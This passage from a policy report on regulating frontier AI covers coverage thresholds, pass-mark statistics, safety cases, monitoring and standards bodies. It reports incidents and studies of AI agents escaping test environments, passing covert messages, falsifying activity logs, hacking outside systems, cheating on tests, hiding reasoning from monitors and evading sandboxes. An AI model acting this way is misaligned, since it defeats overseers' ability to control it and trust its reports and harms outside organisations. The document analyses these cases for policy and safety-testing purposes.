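The main disagreement is therefore about timing and who makes the final decision. Amodei would give the government power to block a release from the start, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, whereas Hassabis would wait for a proven method. Waiting avoids forcing companies to pass a bad test. It also suited an administration that had repeatedly rejected licensing, and Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) called the idea politically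 astute. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that the method was proven, or by when. If a body funded by the laboratories made that decision, the voluntary stage could last a long time.

### Whether companies should write the plans

A company that proposes its own regulation can choose risks it already tests for and procedures it already follows, so that its rivals bear more of the cost of adapting. It can also be precise about the clauses that help it and vague about the rest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI, in a proposal published shortly before Amodei's essay, had specified pre-emption (the displacement of state law by federal law) far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the scheme would need to work.

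Self-interest doesn't fully explain these plans. Amodei asks for a power that the government could use against Anthropic's own products, and Hassabis exempts start-ups that are behind the frontier. Both men can also fairly reply that their companies have much of the expertise. Amodei notes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and Hassabis would have the laboratories advise on the first tests until the new body could write its own and keep them secret.

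The reply has become weaker as governments have hired their own specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that AISI has more than 100 of them and that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks. The Commons committee found that AISI lacks guaranteed access to models before release. A statute could provide that access without letting companies decide what counts as a pass. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reached a similar position on a plan that AI executives put to the G7, a group of leading democracies. It argued that governments should accept the offer, but join the process themselves, include civil society and make the results enforceable.

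### When a white paper is ready to become law

A plan is ready for drafting when the drafters would not have to make its main decisions themselves. First, they need defined terms. The EU's white paper had a working definition of "high-risk" that legislators could criticise and replace, but in Britain the Commons committee's list of gaps begins with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

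The plan should also name an authority with the staff to enforce it. Narayan said in his October speech that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Amodei leaves open whether a public agency or private organisations would do the testing, and Hassabis's plan depends on a body that does not yet exist.

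A cost estimate lets legislators compare a rule with its alternatives. The Commission's 2021 proposal came with an estimate that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it. This gave companies specific figures to dispute. Hassabis says that funding for the body he proposes "would need to be substantial", but neither his essay nor Amodei's estimates the cost of testing a frontier model.

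The last sign is that a suitable test already exists. California could legislate quickly partly because its disclosure law didn't need a test, but an authority that blocks releases needs a measurement it can defend and a limit to compare it with. Hassabis would make review compulsory only once such a method exists, while Amodei would create the power to block releases first and rely on the testers to develop their methods.

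## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A law on frontier models has to separate the few developers it targets from the thousands of companies that train or adapt AI. Legislators usually do this based on training compute, the developer's revenue, or what the model can do in tests, or by letting an authority name particular models. Many laws combine two of these methods. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

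### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to plan how many chips to use and for how long. The usual approximation is six operations per parameter for each token (a short fragment of text) that the model trains on. About two of those operations are used to make the model's prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

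Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

| Law | Training compute | Developer's annual revenue |
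|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (strictest duties) | 10^25 | No test |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the fuller duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the fuller duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the fuller duties |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (safety duties) | 10^26 | No test |

The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for basic duties such as technical documentation, as CSIS notes. South Korea's figure comes from the decree that implements its Act. All three American laws have been enacted, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

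Training compute is a poor guide to a model's capability. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. On those estimates, a 10^26 threshold would cover Grok 4 but not rivals that are about as good.

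A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that cheaper computing and continued investment could push many more developers over the threshold. Better training methods, meanwhile, let a company build an equally capable model with less compute, which can keep it below the threshold.

California's legislature required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under the statute, reproduced on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, officials must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because outsiders mostly have to estimate it. The department can only recommend changes,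 so moving the threshold still takes a new law.

### Why most new Claude models fall below the line

Anthropic said in early 2025 that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Most of its later models have still used fewer than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article on how to track models' progress (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released that year were below the 10^26 threshold. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

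The legal implications depend on which operations count. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) or other material modification. If Kaplan's figure had left out the later stages, many of the models might still have crossed the threshold. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that it includes them, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

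Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under California law, so Anthropic doesn't owe the state a transparency report for them, however capable they are. The same probably holds in New York and Illinois, whose definitions are close to California's. South Korea also counts cumulative training compute. The EU's count is broader, because the AI Act's recitals include the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. The EU's threshold is also a tenth of California's, so it would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

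Anthropic may well remain covered in California, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single model with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote only that "most" models were below that threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, were above it. If so, Anthropic still has to write and follow a safety framework, but the duties tied to individual models apply only to its largest ones. A rival that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under the California law.

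Nesov's other guesses suggest this could become realistic quickly. He supposed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient. An equally capable model would now need roughly the threshold of 10^26 operations. These are an outsider's estimates, and Kaplan found that such estimates have typically been too high for Claude. But even if they are off by a factor of two, the threshold would fall within the range of compute used to train frontier models instead of well below it.

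Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring most of these models back in, along with many that are no longer near the frontier. Another option is to count more of the compute behind a model. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers. SB 53's definition doesn't mention the compute used for the larger model. An earlier version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The legislature dropped that clause, and CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models built without distillation.

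### Revenue and spending

A revenue test exempts companies that can't afford a compliance department. It is easy to check from a company's accounts, and SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid coverage by splitting into smaller companies.

A revenue threshold can miss dangerous models because it measures only sales. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train an extremely capable model before selling much. SB 53 also creates a delay by using revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that passes $500 million in February doesn't become a "large" developer until the following January, which is a long time given how quickly AI develops.

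Some legislators have used spending thresholds, either alongside compute or in place of it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It would cover a developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. This could cover a model like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost $6 million, if its developer spent enough on the experiments leading up to it. But outsiders would struggle to verify those costs, and the same capability gets cheaper every year.

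### Capability and designation

Testing what a model can do is the most direct approach, since capability is the reason for regulating these models. Its main drawback is that a developer can't be sure a model is covered until the model has been trained and tested, by which point some of the duties should already have applied.

The result also depends on how much computation the tester lets the model use. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes how some models now keep improving when they get far more computation per task than they had in training. A tester with a modest budget could place such a model below the threshold, and a well-funded user could then push it above. The US government keeps the capability threshold for its review programme classified, which makes the threshold hard to game but also hard for outsiders to apply.

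Pretraining loss, a measure discussed in Kaplan's article, might avoid some of these problems. It scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike compute, it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each laboratory use it to set limits and not cross them until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a given milestone. But pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack a bank.

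The last option is to let an authority decide case by case. The European AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, which triggers the strictest duties. A draft of SB 53 had a weaker version. It would have required California's attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if he found that smaller developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, but only a new law could have extended the definition to cover them. CSIS calls this procedure slower but more democratic. The final law includes neither approach.

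Designation can cover a dangerous small model that no formula would catch, the kind Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047. But it works only if officials hear about the model in time, and developers can't plan around a decision officials haven't made yet. It seems better as a backstop than as the main test. Toh and Jain (2026) propose something similar in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, using compute to set "a floor, not a ceiling" and letting evaluations of dangerous capabilities move a model into a stricter category.

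### When the duties begin

A law also has to specify when a covered developer's obligations begin. The earliest practical point is the start of training. Under SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer once it begins training a model on which it intends to use enough compute to qualify. The EU Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Starting this early gives officials useful warning, but they do not yet have a finished model to test.

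Most safety duties therefore begin at deployment, so the definition of deployment matters a great deal. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. California's definition would cover it, but excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. This exception is sensible, because otherwise sending a model to outside testers would count as deployment. But it also gives developers a reason to describe an early commercial release as an evaluation.

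Internal use is harder to regulate, and a recent incident showed why it matters. In June and July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They left each other secret messages on a message board, falsified parts of their activity logs and hacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. METR, which investigated, thought the agents' main motive was to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

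The attack happened without any release, so a check before public release could not have prevented it. It also fell outside SB 53's incident reporting requirements. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or some catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, except during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators. OpenAI had limited the investigators' access to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May.

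Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

California has some rules for internal use. Besides the regular risk summaries for state officials, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", in the words of the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The word "extensively" leaves a lot of room for argument. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would go further on reporting. Its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm, though it leaves out deception of the developer, according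 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Even a strict rule on internal use might not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during a test. A law can't require a developer to evaluate a model before first running it, but it could require the developer to isolate the model properly before giving it tools or any route to a network. For this kind of accident, giving a model that access looks like a better trigger for legal requirements than internal use or release.

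### Modified models and open weights

Companies and hobbyists often adapt models that someone else trained, and SB 53 leaves nearly all of them out. A person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's enormous model is exempt. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company counts as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cutoff would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

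The most dangerous modifications can be very cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. A modification that cheap would fall below any sensible compute threshold. Regulating everyone who fine-tunes a model would not work either, because there are huge numbers of them, most do nothing risky, and malicious ones would ignore the law.

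The duty then has to fall on the original developer, so regulators must decide whether to exempt models with open weights. People can run such models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and inspect them independently, without relying on a handful of large companies. A US government report concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting these models. But nobody can recall downloaded copies, and a safety test of the original model is weak evidence about the safety of versions that other people have altered.

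Toh and Jain accept these benefits for less capable models but would not let anyone download the most capable ones. A less drastic rule would let developers publish a model's weights if they first showed that it remains acceptably safe after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. This is a real burden that developers of closed models avoid, but it reflects what people can do with downloaded weights. The EU takes a middle position, excusing open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights.

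### Small developers

The main argument for exempting small developers is cost. Safety staff and lawyers take a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's, and rules that only large companies can afford would protect those companies from competition. The Reason Foundation favours narrow coverage and one definition of the frontier across the states, so that developers don't have to follow a dozen sets of rules.

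A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has probably spent a great deal of money, even if it is "small" in the sense of having few customers. Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and still fell short of that line. California compromises by asking developers below its revenue threshold only for a basic transparency report. This is reasonable because the report requires little beyond what a developer already knows about its own model.

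Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the federal draft has the same $500 million test for its main duties. It would also exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less from all the frontier rules. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations would owe no federal transparency report. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years, so the laboratory might not owe California a report either.

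## Writing a requirement that a model can pass or fail

Once a law covers a developer, someone has to write down what the developer or its model must achieve. "The model must be safe" is too vague, because an inspector can't measure it and a court can't tell when a company has broken it.

### Four ways to write the same rule

One risk is that a model helps an unskilled person mount a serious cyberattack. To address it, a regulator could require a process, set a capability limit that triggers safeguards, demand a measured level of performance, or ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. The wording in this table is illustrative.

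| Form | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Process | Before deployment, a team that did not build the model tests how far it helps people without security training to carry out attacks. A named executive reads the results and signs the release decision. |
| Capability limit | If people without security training succeed in a simulated attack at least twice as often with the model as without it, the developer must add filters, identity checks and monitoring before deployment. |
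| Performance level | The safeguards must fail in under 1% of attempts to get help with an attack, shown with 95% confidence on test material that the regulator keeps secret. |
| Safety case | The developer must submit a structured argument, with evidence, that the model creates no unacceptable risk of a serious attack by an unskilled person. An assessor must accept it before deployment. |

An inspector can check compliance with the process rule from documents, and the rule is less likely to become outdated because it names no particular test. But a model can't fail it, because, as with a duty to disclose, a developer that follows the process complies even if the results are alarming.

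Most companies' safety frameworks use capability limits, so developers don't have to add safeguards to weaker models. But it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a limit. In the example above, if 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

Anthropic has run into a harder version of this problem with its threshold for models that could automate AI research. By February 2026 its models did so well on the relevant tests that the results could no longer show whether they had crossed the threshold, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) objected that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys, and that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR later examined the company's August risk report with access to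 extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but says the models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold. If informed people with access to the evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a legal duty that depends on the answer will produce disputes.

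A required performance level gives the clearest verdict, and Chinese regulators already set numerical pass marks for chatbots. But the number means little without the details of the test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer announcing that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. Developers making such claims typically withhold the prompts and don't explain why they chose the threshold. The paper also cites research showing that when one system appears easier to attack than another, it is often because the researchers measured success differently.

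A safety case lets the developer choose what evidence to present, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But a safety case works as a pass-or-fail rule only if the assessor is able and willing to reject a weak one.

### How many attempts a pass mark needs

Suppose the rule requires a failure rate under 1% with 95% confidence. Call the true failure rate p. If the attempts are independent, a safeguard survives one attempt with probability 1 − p and survives n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants a safeguard that sits exactly on the 1% limit to have at most a 5% chance of surviving the whole test by luck:

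(1 − 0.01)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the tester needs 299 attempts without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, or 2,995 attempts. A limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as much testing. If there are no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible after the test is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

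If the rule tolerates one failure, the tester has to count the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

A test that allows one failure needs at least 473 attempts. It is somewhat fairer to the developer than a test that allows no failures in 299 attempts. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the legal limit, has a 22% chance of passing the zero-failure test and still only a 32% chance of passing the longer one. To be 95% sure of passing the zero-failure test, a developer would need a safeguard that fails about once in 5,800 attempts. A regulator can reject fewer compliant safeguards by running a much larger test that allows more failures.

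Retakes make it easier to pass by chance. A safeguard exactly at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, so a developer allowed to run ten fresh tests and submit the best result would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. The rule therefore has to limit retakes or count all the results together.

By the same formula, an attacker who can make 299 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Such a safeguard therefore offers little protection against persistent attackers unless the company notices them early and cuts them off.

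Some failures are also so rare that tests of this size would probably miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of roughly one in 47,000 if each incident involved a single transcript. At that rate, 2,995 test runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one incident.

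### When attempts are not independent

Testers usually produce a large test set by varying a small number of ideas. Suppose 299 attempts consist of 23 tricks, each worded 13 ways, and the safeguard responds the same way to every wording of a trick. The tester then has only 23 independent results. If none of them is a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is under about 12%.

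Real attackers depart even further from the assumption, because they learn from each refusal and keep whatever works. Once one person finds a phrasing that defeats the filter, thousands of others can copy it. The failure rate in a test therefore measures how often the safeguard fails against the tester's attacks, and it can be a very bad estimate of how often it fails against anyone else's.

Whether an AI system passes a safety test can depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. The UK's AISI showed this in an experiment published in November 2026. Researchers gave an AI agent routine cloud-computing jobs along with a secret harmful task, such as switching off two-factor authentication. A monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then reviewed the agent's actions and reasoning. The monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of successful harmful actions when the researchers used standard attacks and up to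 23% when they optimised the attacks, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*. If a requirement had limited missed actions to 1%, the same monitor could have passed on the standard attacks and exceeded the limit by a factor of more than 20 on the optimised ones. The study used only 30 tasks and a monitoring system that is no longer in service, so it doesn't give a failure rate for current monitors.

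A regulator could deal with adaptive attackers by setting a minimum attack effort instead of a maximum failure rate. A model might pass if a team of specialists who know how its safeguards work fails to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round its safety rules, in 40 hours. AISI already records something similar. Its testers could bypass every system they had examined by December 2025, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Hours of effort are easier to relate to a real attacker than a percentage. However, the hours depend on who is on the team, and a bypass that takes experts a week to find can spread in an afternoon once someone posts it online.

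### Other reasons a result can mislead

Testers may miss a dangerous capability because they didn't try hard enough to draw it out. In AISI's jailbreak tests, a team that gave up after an hour could have failed the older model and passed the newer one, although both had a general bypass. Pre-release tests are often short. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to the model and ran a small number of its own tests. It called the assessment preliminary and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. A requirement should therefore specify the minimum effort: how long the testers have, what tools the model gets, how much computation it may use on each task, and whether the testers can switch off its safeguards or retrain it.

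Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because its staff had misconfigured it. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing infrastructure. If it had got the answer that way, a test scored only on correct answers would have counted this as evidence of a skill the model hadn't used. Testers therefore have to check how the model got its answers as well as count the correct ones.

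Models' growing ability to recognise tests matters most for alignment testing, which aims to find out what a model would do if it thought nobody was checking. METR (2026) warned in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that such awareness could weaken the results. A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In the four Claude incidents, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. How a model treats targets it has been told are imaginary is uncertain evidence of how it will treat real ones.

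Finally, the product that customers use may differ from the one that passed the test. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but for the next eleven months they did not run on its contractors' 133 million conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A laboratory test of the filters could not have revealed this. A rule can address the problem by limiting the pass to a specified model with specified safeguards, requiring a new test after significant changes, and requiring the developer to check regularly that the safeguards are running.

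### Safety cases

Every test has such gaps, so engineers in other dangerous industries combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to fields such as cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. In the cyberattack example, the main claim might be that the model does not materially increase the chance of a serious attack by an unskilled person. The developer could argue that the model can't give enough help, citing trials with novices. It could argue instead that safeguards block the help, citing a pass-mark test like the one above, or that its staff would detect and ban an attacker in time.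 The developer also has to explain why the evidence for each claim is sufficient. An assessor who doubts the novice trials can then see which conclusions depend on them.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. One AI example they examined claims that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, then goes straight to test evidence without arguing why that evidence is enough. Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and the tests before release are only part of the argument for their safety. An AI developer's case should similarly cover decisions about training data and model design, and continue until the model is retired.

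Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company had already decided. They discuss a related criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that developers would do better to gather evidence than to build an argument for a conclusion they want. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk from the start. That is how it should work, but a company that writes the safety case and also wants to sell the product has a strong incentive to argue that the product is safe.

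A weak case is harder to spot when the evidence for it is secret. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for scientific papers that a regulator could adapt. Developers could show dangerous test material to reviewers in confidence, but they could not use material they can't share even confidentially to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

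Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case and shows how an outside assessor might judge one. It covers models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The part on misalignment, which concerns models that might deliberately undermine the organisations using them, makes eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. Much of the rest depends on that claim, because finding no sign of serious misalignment is reassuring only if the company would have noticed the signs.

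Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It had called the risk "very low" in February, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had reached much the same conclusion about the company's models from the summer of 2025.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

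The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

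The wording of a legal requirement would therefore have decided the outcome. METR's review would have let the models through if the law had required only that the risk be low, but it would have been grounds to refuse release if the developer had to demonstrate that the risk was low. The second wording is much stricter, and it fits METR's reasoning better, because reassurance based on a model's limited abilities no longer holds once the developer trains a more capable one. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities could change suddenly, and that its models could have stronger covert capabilities and more awareness of tests than it believes.

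### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Monitoring is one of the main grounds for claiming that a company would notice misbehaviour. A monitor, often another AI model, reads an agent's actions and sometimes the reasoning it writes down while it works. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how this kind of oversight might degrade. On 2 December, AISI published results from its own pre-release tests. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

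One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only those that would take the student about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A monitor that depends on written reasoning has no reasoning to check in such cases.

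The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content without being told to.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

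The 45% figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The higher figure is the better measure of the model's ability to escape, but the lower one might better estimate how often it would escape when told to. Under a legal limit of 20%, the model would fail if the drafters meant the higher figure and pass if they meant the lower one. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure describes the product that customers use.

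In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI considers monitoring still useful but sees no sign that the trend toward harder monitoring will reverse by itself. It treats the problem as urgent because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Any pass mark that relies on a model's written reasoning therefore needs an early review date, because the test can lose its value within a generation or two of models, even if nobody games it.

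### Whether the science is ready for binding tests

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but writes in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests companies use, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should concentrate for now on producing and publishing much more evidence, so that competitors can copy what works and independent scientists can check the evaluators' judgement. But she expects that keeping the risk acceptable will eventually require shared technical standards, enforced across the whole industry and internationally.

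Others argue that regulators can require the best test available now, without waiting for a perfect one, and replace it when researchers develop something better. The EU AI Act does roughly this. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Article 55 requires models to be evaluated using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The test methods can therefore change without any change to the legal duty. Britain's experience with safety cases also supports this approach, since its regulators set goals for dangerous industries without prescribing every test in advance.

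The evidence varies by risk, but testers can already measure something useful about safeguards against misuse. AISI's specialists can try to break a filter, record how long it takes and compare one generation with the next. These tests are imperfect, but if specialists break a safeguard in ten minutes, that is good evidence that the product isn't ready, even without a mature science. A pass is much weaker evidence, as the monitor that missed up to 23% of optimised attacks shows. A binding test for misuse therefore makes sense now to keep clearly inadequate safeguards off the market, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

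Cotra's objection is much stronger when applied to loss of control. A model may pass a test only because it recognised the test or hid what it was doing, and METR could not establish from Anthropic's report that the company's methods would catch a more dangerous model. A numerical pass mark for alignment would reward developers for training models to meet it. For now, the law would do better to require developers to publish their evidence and show how their methods perform on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Assessors would also have a definite ground for rejection, because a developer whose methods miss deliberately introduced problems has no basis for claiming that it would find real ones.

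## How consensus standards are made and gain legal force

Legislators rarely write technical tests themselves. They can leave the detail to a standards body, whose members agree on what is called a consensus standard. Compliance is voluntary until a law, a court or a contract makes the standard binding. Boiler safety has worked this way for more than a century, and the EU chose the same method for high-risk systems under its AI Act.

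### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, run a joint committee on AI. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States. When a member proposes a project, two-thirds of the committee members that vote must approve it, and several must promise to send experts.

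Those experts write working drafts, and the committee comments on each version until its members broadly agree. The national bodies then open the draft to public comment and vote on it, which takes 12 weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the experts make technical changes in response to comments, the members vote again before publication. The process normally takes about three years. "Consensus" means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, so it doesn't require unanimity.

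The European bodies CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps. They hold a public consultation, called an enquiry, and then usually a formal vote. Once a European standard passes, every national member must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

Standards bodies don't pay the experts, whose employers usually cover their time and travel. This is easy for a large technology company and hard for a charity. The bodies earn much of their income by selling the finished standards.

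The EU subsidises some of the weaker participants. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that in an average year it gives €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC, for all their work on standards and not only AI. Another programme has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. That is roughly €7,800 each, enough for some meetings but not for three years of an expert's time.

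### The main texts for AI

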